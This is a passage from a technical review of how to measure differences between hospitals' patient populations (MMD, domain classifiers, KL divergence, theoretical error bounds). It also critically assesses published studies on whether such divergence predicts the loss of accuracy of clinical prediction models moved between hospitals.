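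The choice of kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that a linear kernel lacks this property. A linear kernel multiplies the two patients' values for each covariate and adds the products, so its MMD compares only averages. In the correlation example, it is exactly zero. A Gaussian kernel that is far too wide has almost the same weakness. Making h ten times as large reduces MMD² from 0.010 to 0.000005. A common rule sets h to the median distance between patients, which is roughly where the 1.66 comes from.

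The simplest estimate also includes each patient's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. With 500 patients per hospital, this would add about 0.0016 to the 0.010. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an unbiased version that leaves out these self-comparisons. It can be slightly negative when the hospitals are alike.

MMD is always finite, even if some target patients are unlike anyone at the source. But it has no unit like the nat, and its size depends on the kernel, so interpreting it requires a permutation baseline that shows how large it would be by chance.

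It can also miss a difference that affects only a few of many covariates. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) addresses this problem. The squared distance between two patients from the same hospital averages 2 for each standardised covariate. If one covariate's average differs by half a standard deviation between hospitals, the average squared distance between patients from different hospitals is 0.25 higher. That raises it from 2 to 2.25 with one covariate, but only from 600 to 600.25 with 300 independent covariates.

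### Training a classifier to tell hospitals apart

A domain classifier is a model trained to predict which of two hospitals a record came from. The analyst pools the records, labels each with its hospital and fits an ordinary classifier. If the two hospitals' records follow the same distribution, the classifier's AUROC on held-out records should be about 0.5.

The classifier's probabilities also give the density ratio, which is how much more common a set of covariates is at one hospital than at the other. Let P be the target's distribution and Q the source's, with n_P and n_Q patients in the pooled data. Let s(x) be the classifier's probability that a record with covariates x came from the target. Among pooled records with those covariates, the number from the target is proportional to n_P × P(x), and the number from the source to n_Q × Q(x). If s(x) is accurate, its odds are the ratio of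 the two:

s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = n_P P(x) / (n_Q Q(x))

Rearranging gives the density ratio r(x):

r(x) = P(x) / Q(x) = [s(x) / (1 − s(x))] × (n_Q / n_P)

KL(target||source) is then the average of log r(x) over the target's patients, preferably ones the classifier was not trained on.

The last factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 2,000 source and 500 target patients, a record with s(x) = 0.5 has a density ratio of 4, because both samples contribute equal numbers of such patients but the target sample is a quarter of the size. Leaving out the correction would lower every log ratio by log 4, or 1.39, and could easily make the estimated KL negative. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* (Tuwani and Beam, 2023) includes the correction. Shen and colleagues didn't need it because they used samples of equal size.

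Shen and colleagues also used a simpler score, the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct hospital for patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. When the samples from the two hospitals are the same size, the score is about 0.5 if the hospitals are alike and close to 1 if they are very different.

The classifier can use only differences that its form allows. In the correlation example, the true log ratio between the first hospital and the second is

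log r(x) = 0.223 − 0.281 (x₁² + x₂²) + 0.938 x₁x₂

A logistic regression on x₁ and x₂ alone has no squared or product terms, so its AUROC would be 0.5 however many patients were included. Shen and colleagues used a logistic classifier, which may therefore have missed differences in how covariates combine. Boosted trees can detect these differences, but they need more data and may output probabilities that are too extreme.

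### When hospitals are too easy to separate

If the covariates are jointly normal with the same covariance matrix at both hospitals, the best possible classifier's AUROC and the KL divergence have a simple relationship:

KL = [Φ⁻¹(AUROC)]²

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations. The table gives this KL, and the value that remains after clipping. Shen and colleagues clipped the classifier's probabilities, replacing any below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 0.99 with 0.99.

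| AUROC of the classifier | True KL (nats) | KL after clipping (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.94 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| 0.99 | 5.41 | 3.65 |
| 0.999 | 9.55 | 4.32 |

Clipping prevents a single probability of 0 or 1 from making the estimate infinite. But with samples of equal size, it also limits each log ratio, and their average, to at most log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, so very different pairs of hospitals all get values just below 4.6. Tuwani and Beam found an average AUROC of 0.94 between eICU hospitals, which is low enough that clipping has little effect.

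Removing the limit would not fix the estimate. Suppose a covariate's means at the two hospitals are eight standard deviations apart and each hospital has 500 patients. The samples almost certainly don't overlap, so a logistic regression can always improve its fit by making its curve steeper. The true coefficient is 8, but the fitted one grows without bound, as *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows for this kind of example. The estimated density ratios are then meaningless, even though the regression assigns every patient to the correct hospital.

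Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the "density-chasm" problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). In their experiments, estimates usually became poor when KL exceeded about 20 nats. One test compared two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 0.000001, for which the true KL is about 13 nats. The classifier had the correct form and only one unknown parameter, yet its estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

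Methods that fit the density ratio directly, without a classifier, can also fail. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) proves that one such estimate doesn't exist if the average of the first sample's features lies outside the range spanned by the second sample. A single drug code can cause this. If 5% of the target's patients have a code that no source patient has, the code's average is 0.05 at the target, but its value is 0 for every source patient.

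Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to create a chain of intermediate datasets, each only slightly different from the next, and multiply the density ratios between neighbours. For categorical data, they build each intermediate record by taking some variables from one dataset and the rest from the other. The method accurately estimated divergences above 30 nats. Between two hospitals that treat similar patients, though, a divergence that large is more likely to come from a difference in record-keeping, and finding the cause is more useful than improving the estimate.

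### Different patients or different records?

A classifier trained to tell hospitals apart uses whatever separates them best, which may have nothing to do with the patients. Its AUROC can get close to 1 just because the hospitals record creatinine in different units, or because only one of them uses a particular drug code.

Differences in testing habits are harder to spot. In the earlier lactate example, hospital A tested 20% of patients and hospital B tested 80%. A classifier that used only whether each patient had a lactate result would distinguish the two hospitals' patients with an AUROC of 0.80. Several smaller differences can have a similar effect. If one hospital ordered each of ten tests for 40% of patients and the other for 60%, with each test ordered independently of the rest, the AUROC would be about 0.81.

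Hospitals often differ in which values are missing. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* reports such differences for some tests in a Japanese database, even though all the hospitals belonged to the same medical group. It attributes them partly to the patients' backgrounds, so missing values can also reflect real differences in case mix. In *Initial data analysis of the national German transplantation registry*, the identity of the transplant or follow-up centre helped to predict which values were missing. The pattern of missing values would therefore help a classifier to identify the centre.

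Shen and colleagues deliberately left missing values unfilled, to capture differences in the data as each hospital recorded them. That suits a model that will receive the same raw data, but the resulting distance mixes patients with testing practice. An analyst can separate the two, at least roughly, by training several classifiers:

- One receives only indicators of which values are missing. A high AUROC points to testing or recording practice.
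- Another receives only covariates that most hospitals record in the same way, such as age and sex. A high AUROC here is better evidence of different patients.
- A third receives everything except the most influential columns of the full classifier. If removing one column cuts the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.65, the analyst should check that column's units and codes.
- A fourth compares two periods at the same hospital. Its AUROC shows how much separation arises without any change of hospital.

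Removing a column can't increase the true KL divergence, and by the chain rule the decrease is the divergence that column adds to the others. A column can have errors even if removing it causes only a small decrease. For example, if creatinine and urea both have the wrong units, the decrease from removing either one can be small because the hospital can still be identified from the other.

Another check is to compare similar patients. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) tests whether a pretrained model's representations of brain scans can be used to identify the scanning site as well as the diagnosis, and groups some of the scans by site and by whether the participant was healthy. With health records, the analyst could train a classifier to tell hospitals apart using only patients of similar age with the same diagnosis. If it still separates the hospitals easily, differences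 in treatment, testing or coding become more likely explanations than case mix.

### Generative models and learned representations

An analyst can train a generative model on one hospital's records and use it to judge how unusual another hospital's patients would be there. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. An autoencoder trained on the first hospital's records reconstructs a record less accurately the less it resembles them, so the reconstruction error measures how much each patient differs from that hospital's patients.

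They applied this to 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. Each hospital in turn was the target, and the other four were the source. The source hospitals can send the trained autoencoder to any number of targets without sending records, whereas a domain classifier needs records from both source and target and must be retrained for each pair. The autoencoder also gives every patient a score, so a hospital can find the patients for whom the model has the least relevant training data.

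In a simulation with two covariates, the autoencoder's scores followed the shape of the source data, while a logistic domain classifier sometimes rated points far from the source data as more similar to it than points nearby. The comparison is biased toward the autoencoder, because a classifier that allowed curved boundaries would avoid some of these errors.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error isn't a density, and the network may reconstruct an unusual record well if the record's covariates follow familiar patterns. The error also doesn't show which kinds of source patients are absent from the target. In the Dutch study, an imputation model fitted to the source's data filled in the target's missing values, which would tend to make incomplete records look more familiar than they were.

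Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, compared ten eICU hospitals using diagnosis and medication codes. They used a language model to turn each code's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each hospital, they trained a variational autoencoder to estimate how probable a patient's embedding would be there. They defined the distance from a source hospital to a target hospital as the absolute difference between the average log probabilities of the two hospitals' patients, both calculated with the source's model.

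This distance equals KL(target||source) plus a term for how much more varied the target's patients are than the source's, so it isn't a KL divergence. The two parts can cancel. If the source's covariates were uncorrelated and the target's had a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the distance would be zero although the KL divergence is 0.223.

The distance also depends on how the model represents patients. It was 74.06 with embeddings from BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, and 50.77 for the same patients with embeddings that add up BioBERT's representations of a code and of the broader categories above it. The second method gives related codes more similar embeddings, so it may reduce differences that arise only because hospitals choose different codes for similar conditions. But a smaller distance isn't necessarily better, because an embedding that represented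 all patients identically would reduce it to zero.

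## Why might divergence predict a loss of accuracy, and when does it not?

A model's error rate depends on which patients it is used for. If it makes more mistakes on older patients, its error rate will rise at a hospital with more older patients. When two hospitals have nearly the same distribution of covariates, such a change can only be small. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a link between divergence and loss of accuracy.

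### From KL divergence to a limit on the error rate

Suppose a hospital uses a fixed threshold to turn predicted risks into yes-or-no predictions. Let e(x) be the probability that the prediction is wrong for a patient with covariates x. Under pure covariate shift, such a patient has the same risk at both hospitals, so e(x) is also the same. If P is the target's distribution and Q is the source's, then

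error at target − error at source = Σ e(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]

Since e(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model is always wrong about the kinds of patient that are more common at the target hospital and always right about everyone else. It then equals the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the two hospitals in the share of patients belonging to any one group. The error rate can't fall by more than TV either, by the same argument with the hospitals swapped.

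Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance in turn:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short proof. Take the group whose share differs most, and let it make up a share a of patients at the target and b at the source, so that TV = a − b. Sorting patients into only two categories, inside and outside this group, can hide differences but can't create them. The full KL divergence is therefore at least

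a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With b fixed, this expression and its derivative with respect to a are both zero at a = b. Its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4. Integrating twice gives a lower bound of 2(a − b)², so KL ≥ 2TV², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality.

For a model whose only input is BMI, the KL of 0.155 in the earlier example means the error rate can change by at most √0.0775 = 0.28, or 28 percentage points. The true total variation distance is 0.23, so Pinsker's inequality overstates it by only about 0.05. The limit is loose mainly because it allows for the worst case, in which the model is wrong about everyone with a BMI above 30 and right about everyone below. If the model were wrong about 15% of the first group and 5% of the second, its error rate would rise by only 2.3 points, from 7.7% to 10.0%.

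At a KL of 2, Pinsker's inequality places no limit on the change in accuracy. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 however large KL becomes, but at a KL of 2 it still allows a change of up to 93 percentage points. Real hospitals can differ this much. By the formula for domain classifiers given earlier, Tuwani and Beam's average result for eICU hospitals corresponds to a KL of about 2.4.

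The limit is also of little use for AUROC. It applies to averages, over patients, of a score between 0 and 1, such as the error rate or the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, but AUROC compares patients who had the outcome with patients who didn't. If 5% of patients die, a group containing 2% of all patients could include up to 40% of the deaths, so a small change in the mix of patients can have a large effect on AUROC.

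Shen and colleagues rely on the same kind of argument when they use divergence to choose which hospitals to add to a training set. They show that adding a dissimilar hospital can increase the divergence between training and test data, which raises the upper limit on error. The error itself may not rise with that limit, so the theory makes the strategy plausible but can't show that it works.

### When the hospitals' outcome rules differ

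The argument so far assumes that patients with the same covariates have the same risk everywhere. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop this assumption. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the risks of a patient with covariates x at the source and the target. In the form that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, uses, their first bound becomes, for a given model,

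error at target ≤ error at source + TV + average of |f_T(x) − f_S(x)|

The last term measures concept shift, so covariates alone can't reveal it.

Ben-David and colleagues' main bound replaces total variation with a smaller quantity. For a class of models, such as all logistic regressions on the same covariates,

error at target ≤ error at source + D + λ

Here D is the largest difference between the hospitals in how often any two models in the class disagree. The term λ is the lowest total error, adding the two hospitals' error rates, that any single model in the class can achieve. The proof compares the imported model with this best joint model:

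- At the target, the imported model can be wrong only if the joint model is wrong or the two disagree.
- The two models disagree more often at the target than at the source by at most D.
- At the source, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the source error of the imported model, D, and the joint model's errors at both hospitals, which are λ.

D has two advantages over KL. It ignores differences between patients that cannot affect where two models in the class disagree, and an analyst can estimate it from covariates without assuming a shape for their distributions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that no method can reliably estimate KL or total variation without such assumptions.

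However, the guarantee requires an enormous amount of data because the full bound includes an allowance for sampling error. For a logistic regression on 14 covariates, at 95% confidence, the allowance is 260 percentage points with 500 patients per hospital and still 24 points with 100,000. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects the loss of accuracy than for calculating an expected loss.

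The unobservable term may also be the largest. Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) derived a related bound in *Transport-based transfer learning on Electronic Health Records* and calculated its terms for patients with different types of insurance at the Boston hospital. They predicted length of stay from diagnosis codes. Error in the target group correlated at 0.70 with the difference in outcome rules, but at only 0.16 with the term for differences in covariates.

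This evidence is weaker than it seems. The difference in outcome rules was on the order of 100 million, which in hours would be more than 11,000 years, too large to come from any difference in care. Li and colleagues fitted linear models with 50 inputs to samples of about 100 admissions, so the fitted rules were probably very unstable. Part of the correlation is also built in, because the prediction error and the difference in rules both measure how far the source's model is from the target's outcomes.

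### Large differences that do no harm

Suppose a model predicts death from age and lactate, and the target hospital's patients differ from the source hospital's only in BMI. The KL divergence between the two populations is 0.155, but the model doesn't use BMI, so the distribution of its predictions doesn't change. If BMI doesn't affect risk among patients with the same age and lactate, the model's accuracy doesn't change either.

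If BMI does affect their risk, the target's heavier patients have a different risk from source patients with the same age and lactate, so a model that ignores BMI makes predictions that are wrong on average. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives shifts in omitted variables as a possible cause of poor calibration.

A shift in a covariate that the model uses can also be harmless, or even helpful, if it brings more patients whose outcomes the model predicts well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested ways of detecting harmful shifts without outcome data, using models pretrained on synthetic tables. They set each method to raise an alarm on 5% of batches when there was no shift. In a dataset on hospital readmission of patients with diabetes, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher on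 the shifted patients, but maximum mean discrepancy and two other distance measures still raised the alarm almost every time.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the outcome rule stays the same, the change in accuracy depends only on how many patients move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. A general measure of distance between populations also responds to movement elsewhere. They designed a detector to respond only to harmful shifts, but on the readmission data it correctly raised no alarm at most 8% of the time. Without outcome data, a detector can't locate the model's mistakes exactly.

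### Harm without any divergence

Now suppose that lactate is the model's only input, and that 20% of patients at each hospital have high lactate. The covariate distributions are identical, so the KL divergence is zero. At the source hospital, 20% of patients with high lactate die, compared with 2% of the others. The target hospital sends every patient with high lactate straight to intensive care, which reduces their death rate to 4%.

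| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high lactate | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths among patients with high lactate | 20% | 4% |
| Deaths among other patients | 2% | 2% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The model loses most of its ability to rank patients, and it overstates the risk of patients with high lactate by a factor of five. No comparison of covariates could have predicted either failure.

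The problem doesn't show up in the error rate either. If the alert threshold is 50%, the model predicts survival for everyone at both hospitals, and its error rate falls from 5.6% at the source to 2.4% at the target because fewer patients die there. Even a KL divergence that included the outcome would be only 0.022 nats from target to source, a seventh of the BMI divergence.

### Divergence has no sign

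A model can gain or lose accuracy when it is used at another hospital, but KL divergence is never negative, so its sign cannot distinguish a gain from a loss. A difference in case mix alone can cause either, even if the model gives every patient exactly the right risk.

Suppose the log-odds of death that such a model predicts, z, has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that death is rare. Almost all patients then survive, so survivors' scores have nearly the same distribution as the whole population's. The distribution among patients who die is proportional to that distribution multiplied by the odds of death, e^z. This multiplication raises the mean by s² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

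A random patient who dies therefore scores s² higher than a random survivor on average. The difference between two such patients has a standard deviation of s√2. The probability that it is positive, which is the AUROC, is approximately

AUROC ≈ Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same formula by assuming normal scores with equal spread in patients with and without the outcome, which works for common outcomes too. They tested it on 9,298 patients admitted with heart attacks in Ontario. For a model of death within 30 days with many covariates, the formula gave 0.855 and the actual AUROC was 0.853. For age alone, it gave 0.790 instead of 0.759, perhaps because age was further from a normal distribution.

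For example, one hospital might have varied patients, with an s of 1.2, and another might have more uniform patients, with an s of 0.8. The average score is the same at both.

| Move | AUROC at source | AUROC at target | KL of scores, target to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied to uniform | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Uniform to varied | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The model's accuracy falls by 0.09 in one direction and rises by 0.09 in the other, where the divergence is larger. Its predicted risks are correct at both hospitals, so neither change reflects a fault in the model, and local training on the same covariates couldn't improve how it ranks patients.

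Real cohorts can behave in much the same way. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, developed a model to predict death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and the pupils' response to light. In the original trial, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 and the AUROC was 0.71, matching the formula. In one of 14 other cohorts, the standard deviation was 1.25 and the AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.81 from the formula.

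But case mix was only part of the explanation. In 12 of the 14 cohorts, scores varied more than in the original trial, yet AUROC rose in only eight of those and fell in the other four. In one of the four, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.10, and AUROC would have been about 0.77 if the model's predicted risks were correct. The actual AUROC was 0.69, so the model's coefficients must have fit those patients poorly.

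The two effects can also cancel out. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a move to a population where the covariate had 1.5 times the spread but only two-thirds the effect. AUROC was 0.92 in both populations, although it would have been 0.96 in the new one if the original effect had held. The model's coefficient was 1.5 times the correct value for the new population, so its calibration slope would be about 0.67. Divergence would correctly indicate that the patients differed, but someone who looked only at AUROC would miss the poor calibration.

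### Why ranking and calibration need separate predictions

The direction of causation partly determines whether a difference in patients affects ranking or calibration. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how the causes are distributed, but not in how they produce their effects.

In prognosis, the covariates are usually causes of a later outcome, as with age and death. A change in case mix is then covariate shift. A model that was perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient stays calibrated, provided that every kind of patient in the target was also in the source, but its AUROC can go up or down.

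In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the covariates, as infection causes fever. A change in case mix is then a change in prevalence, which harms calibration but leaves AUROC the same, as in the earlier example of death rates.

A mortality model is closer to the first case, and a model that recognises sepsis already under way is closer to the second. Many models mix the two. For example, a diagnostic model may include age, which influences the disease instead of resulting from it.

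Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUROC had 8.2 times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration, so van Amsterdam could not test the theory's prediction about calibration.

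### What a more useful measure would compare

A measure of difference should give more weight to covariates that have more effect on the model's predictions. In the BMI and age examples, suppose the predicted log-odds of death rise by 0.05 for each source standard deviation of BMI and by 0.5 for each source standard deviation of age. The target's average BMI is 0.6 standard deviations higher, which raises the average log-odds by 0.03. Its average age is a third of a standard deviation lower, which lowers the average log-odds by 0.17. The age difference therefore changes the average log-odds more than five times as much as the BMI difference, although its KL divergence is less than half as large.

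*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) extends this idea to other kinds of model by comparing feature attributions, which estimate how much each covariate contributed to a prediction. KL is a poor choice for this comparison in a logistic regression because multiplying a covariate by its coefficient leaves KL unchanged, so even a tiny coefficient would not reduce how much the covariate counts. The Wasserstein distance does depend on scale, and it gives the same 0.03 and 0.17 for these examples.

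A hospital can also run the model on its own patients and compare their predicted risks with those of patients at the source. This reduces many covariates to one number per patient, which makes the distributions much easier to estimate. It also accounts for how the covariates combine. If the model's risks are correct, the KL between predicted risks can replace the KL between whole records in the limit on the error rate, and the limit will be at least as tight.

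Unlike divergence, the standard deviation of the log-odds indicates the direction of the change in AUROC. A smaller standard deviation at the target hospital than at the source suggests a lower AUROC, and a larger one suggests a higher AUROC, as long as the model remains correct. If the source hospital published only its AUROC, the target hospital can use the formula to estimate the source's standard deviation. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses this method to estimate the spread of risk from published results. For example, an AUROC of 0.71 implies a standard deviation of about 0.78.

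Predictions can be wrong even when two hospitals have similar distributions of predicted risk, or identical ones, as in the lactate example. Once outcomes are available, two further comparisons help to locate a problem. Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, compared predicted risks among patients with the same outcome, then outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk.

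The models predicted whether emergency patients would have raised troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle. Some used past diagnoses and drugs, and others used electrocardiograms. The researchers compared patients with more than eight visits to the hospital network in the past year to those with fewer. Among patients with the same outcome, predictions from past records differed much more between the two groups than predictions from electrocardiograms did. For both kinds of model, outcomes at a given predicted risk differed only modestly between the groups. Frequent visitors accumulate more diagnoses in their records, so the difference in predictions from past records probably reflects how people use health care as well as how ill they are.

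Even an accurate forecast of calibration wouldn't show whether a model is useful. When Bertsimas and colleagues applied a model from Graz to patients who had surgery alone at the Cleveland Clinic, its predictions of cancer recurrence were well calibrated, but they ranged only from about 20% to 45%. Using them to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

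## How well has divergence predicted loss of accuracy in practice?

Published results range from a weak relationship to an almost perfect one. Researchers move models between many pairs of hospitals and calculate the correlation between how much the hospitals differ and how well the models perform. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in performance that the difference accounts for.

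Three earlier studies used AUROC to measure how well models performed at other hospitals. Song and colleagues (2020) tested models that predict kidney injury, and Singh and colleagues (2022) and Shen and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict mortality. In later studies, Pandian, Vandervest and colleagues (*Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text*, 2025) tested models that assign billing codes to operations, and Bertsimas and colleagues tested models that predict the recurrence of cancer after liver surgery.

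In the table, a positive correlation means that models performed worse when the difference was larger. Each pair of sites counts twice, once in each direction, except in the main result for kidney injury, where one model was applied at five other sites.

| Study | Sites (pairs) | Measure of difference | Needs outcomes from the target? | Measure of performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
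| Song and colleagues | 6 (5) | Adjusted MMD | No | Loss of AUROC | 0.95 |
| Singh and colleagues | 10 (90) | Squared MMD | No | Gap in AUROC and in calibration slope | Low |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 (132) | Score from a domain classifier | No | AUROC compared with a local model | 0.30 |
| Pandian and colleagues | 44 (1,892) | Composite KL | Yes | F1 score at the target | 0.64 |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | 5 and 5 (20 and 20) | KL of covariates and outcome | Yes | Calibration error | 0.61 and 0.74 |

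The highest correlation is based on only five target sites. The next highest are for measures that a hospital can't calculate until it has its own outcome data.

### Mortality models in US intensive care

Singh and colleagues compared ten eICU hospitals on the 14 covariates of their mortality model. Every pair of hospitals differed significantly, so a significance test couldn't have distinguished the transfers that went well from those that went badly. The size of the difference, measured as squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), correlated only weakly with the generalisation gap in both AUROC and calibration slope.

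Part of the problem may be the gap itself, which depends on how easy each hospital's patients are to rank. For a model that moves from hospital A to hospital B, write

gap = E(B) − E(A) − L

where E is the AUROC that a well-suited model would reach at each hospital, and L is the loss from using a model made for other patients. If the model moves from B to A instead, E(B) − E(A) changes sign, but squared MMD stays the same. Over all pairs in both directions, this part of the gap therefore has no correlation with MMD and only obscures any relationship between MMD and L. Suppose that L has a standard deviation of 0.02 across pairs, that E(B) − E(A) has one of 0.06, and that the two are unrelated. Even if MMD predicted L perfectly, its correlation with the gap would be only −0.32.

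Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each imported model with a model trained at the target hospital, testing both on the target's patients. E(B) therefore cancels out, and E(A) isn't part of the comparison. They used the 12 eICU hospitals with the largest number of suitable stays, training each model on 1,500 stays and testing it on 400.

The distance measure that best predicted the change in AUROC was the average probability that a domain classifier assigned to the correct hospital. Its correlation with the change was −0.30, so it accounted for 9% of the variation. KL divergence, estimated from the same kind of classifier, had a weaker negative correlation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with the change, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%.

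Much of the other 91% of the variation was consistent across model types. When Shen and colleagues repeated the transfers with boosted trees, the changes in AUROC correlated at 0.76 with those for logistic regression. A hospital would therefore have predicted the change much better from how another type of model transferred than from the distance between populations. Some of the agreement between the two types of model may be due to chance, if both were tested on the same unusual patients.

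Chance also weakens the correlation with distance. At death rates of 5% to 10%, 400 test patients include only 20 to 40 deaths. If half of the variation in the AUROC changes were due to chance, a true correlation of −0.42 would appear as −0.30.

A model from a distant hospital can outperform one trained locally. Hospital 73 in the database was among the three hospitals most distant from hospital 199, yet a model trained at hospital 199 had an AUROC 0.06 higher on hospital 73's patients than hospital 73's own model. This is probably because hospital 73 had a death rate of only 1.9%, so 1,500 stays there include about 28 deaths to learn from, compared with 75 to 150 at the other hospitals' death rates. The distance between patient populations does not measure how well the source hospital's data can train a model.

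The classifier score also barely changes with which hospital's model is tested at the other. When the samples are the same size, a logistic classifier gives the correct hospital the same average probability for both hospitals' patients. The score therefore couldn't have predicted that models would transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

### Weighting covariates by their importance

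MMD normally treats every covariate alike, and it can't be calculated at all if the target has no data on one of them. Song and colleagues changed both features in their adjusted MMD, which works as follows:

1. Rank the model's variables by how much each one improved AUROC across all the trees in the model, and keep the most important.
2. For each of these variables separately, calculate the MMD between the source's values and the target's.
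3. If the target has no data on a variable, fill the gap with values that would be very unusual at the source, so that its MMD is large.
4. Average the results, giving each variable a weight proportional to its importance.

For example, suppose a model has three variables with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and MMDs of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. The adjusted MMD is 0.032. If the target has no data on the second variable and the filler values give that variable an MMD of 0.90, the adjusted MMD rises to 0.29.

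Song and colleagues' method compares one variable at a time, although they describe the result as a comparison of joint distributions. The method would miss a change in how two covariates vary together, such as temperature and heart rate in the earlier example.

One of their two methods for choosing filler values also can't work as printed. It takes values more than 2.33 standard errors from the source's average, but with 10,000 patients a standard error is only a hundredth of a standard deviation, so about 98% of ordinary values would count as unusual. Their other method, which samples from the top and bottom 1% of the source's distribution, doesn't have this problem.

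They applied the measure to the Kansas model of moderate-to-severe kidney injury. With only the most important variable, the change in creatinine, the correlation between distance and loss of AUROC was 0.15. It rose to 0.95 with the top 13 variables, then gradually fell to 0.91 as they added more. The fitted line for 13 variables was

loss of AUROC = −0.018 + 0.344 × adjusted MMD

The model's AUROC fell by about 0.01 to 0.13 at the five target systems. On the line relating loss to distance, these losses correspond to distances of 0.08 to 0.43. At a distance of zero, the line predicts a small gain, although a model should perform equally well at identical hospitals. Song and colleagues omit the intercept in their example, where a distance of 0.1 lowers AUROC from 0.81 to 0.77. Including it gives 0.79.

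There were five target health systems, so the line appears to be fitted to only five points. A correlation of 0.95 from five independent points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.997. The researchers also chose 13 variables because that number gave the best correlation at these same five sites, which makes it more likely that the correlation partly reflects chance. That choice can't explain the whole result, because the correlation was still 0.91 with many more variables, but the interval for that figure is even wider, at 0.14 to 0.99.

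Song and colleagues then used each of the six health systems in turn as the source, with three types of model. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for at least one choice of the number of variables. The same six systems supplied all the data, so the 18 results aren't independent.

The slope of the line also varied. Across the 18 pooled models, the average slope was 0.257 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.44) and the starting value was −0.014. For a hospital at a distance of 0.43, the pooled line predicts a loss of 0.10. With the same starting value and the slopes at the two ends of the interval, the predicted loss would be 0.02, which would hardly matter, or 0.18, which would make most models useless.

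Lines fitted to one health system fitted the others about as well (p = 0.66 for the difference), and lines fitted to one type of model fitted other types about as well (p = 0.57). But with only six systems, these tests could easily have missed a large difference.

Weighting by importance plausibly helps, because a difference in a variable that the model barely uses should have little effect on its accuracy. But the study didn't compare weighted and unweighted distances at the same sites. Singh and colleagues found a low correlation with an unweighted distance, but they also studied a different outcome, a different type of model and smaller samples, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of weighting.

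### Do missing variables explain the result?

Adjusted MMD is designed to penalise missing variables, so its success in predicting accuracy loss might reflect missing codes more than differences between patients. The missing vancomycin code caused a sudden jump in the distance. But the code was missing from every target system, so its absence raised every distance by about the same amount and can't explain why some systems lost more accuracy than others.

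The 18 models offer a better test of whether missing codes explain the correlation, because six of them used only variables that existed at all six health systems. Only two of the 18 had a correlation below 0.9, so at least four of those six models reached it. Entirely missing codes are therefore not the main explanation. Differences in recording could still contribute, because a variable may exist at a hospital but have values for only a few patients.

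Removing incompatible variables doesn't necessarily make a model transfer well either. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes models that were trained to predict blood pressure using MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, and then tested on 1,060 eICU patients. When a model used only the variables available in both databases, its R² fell from 0.214 in Boston to −0.115 in eICU. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average blood pressure for every patient. A model with 22 variables, some of them filled in, did slightly better in eICU, with an R² of −0.024.

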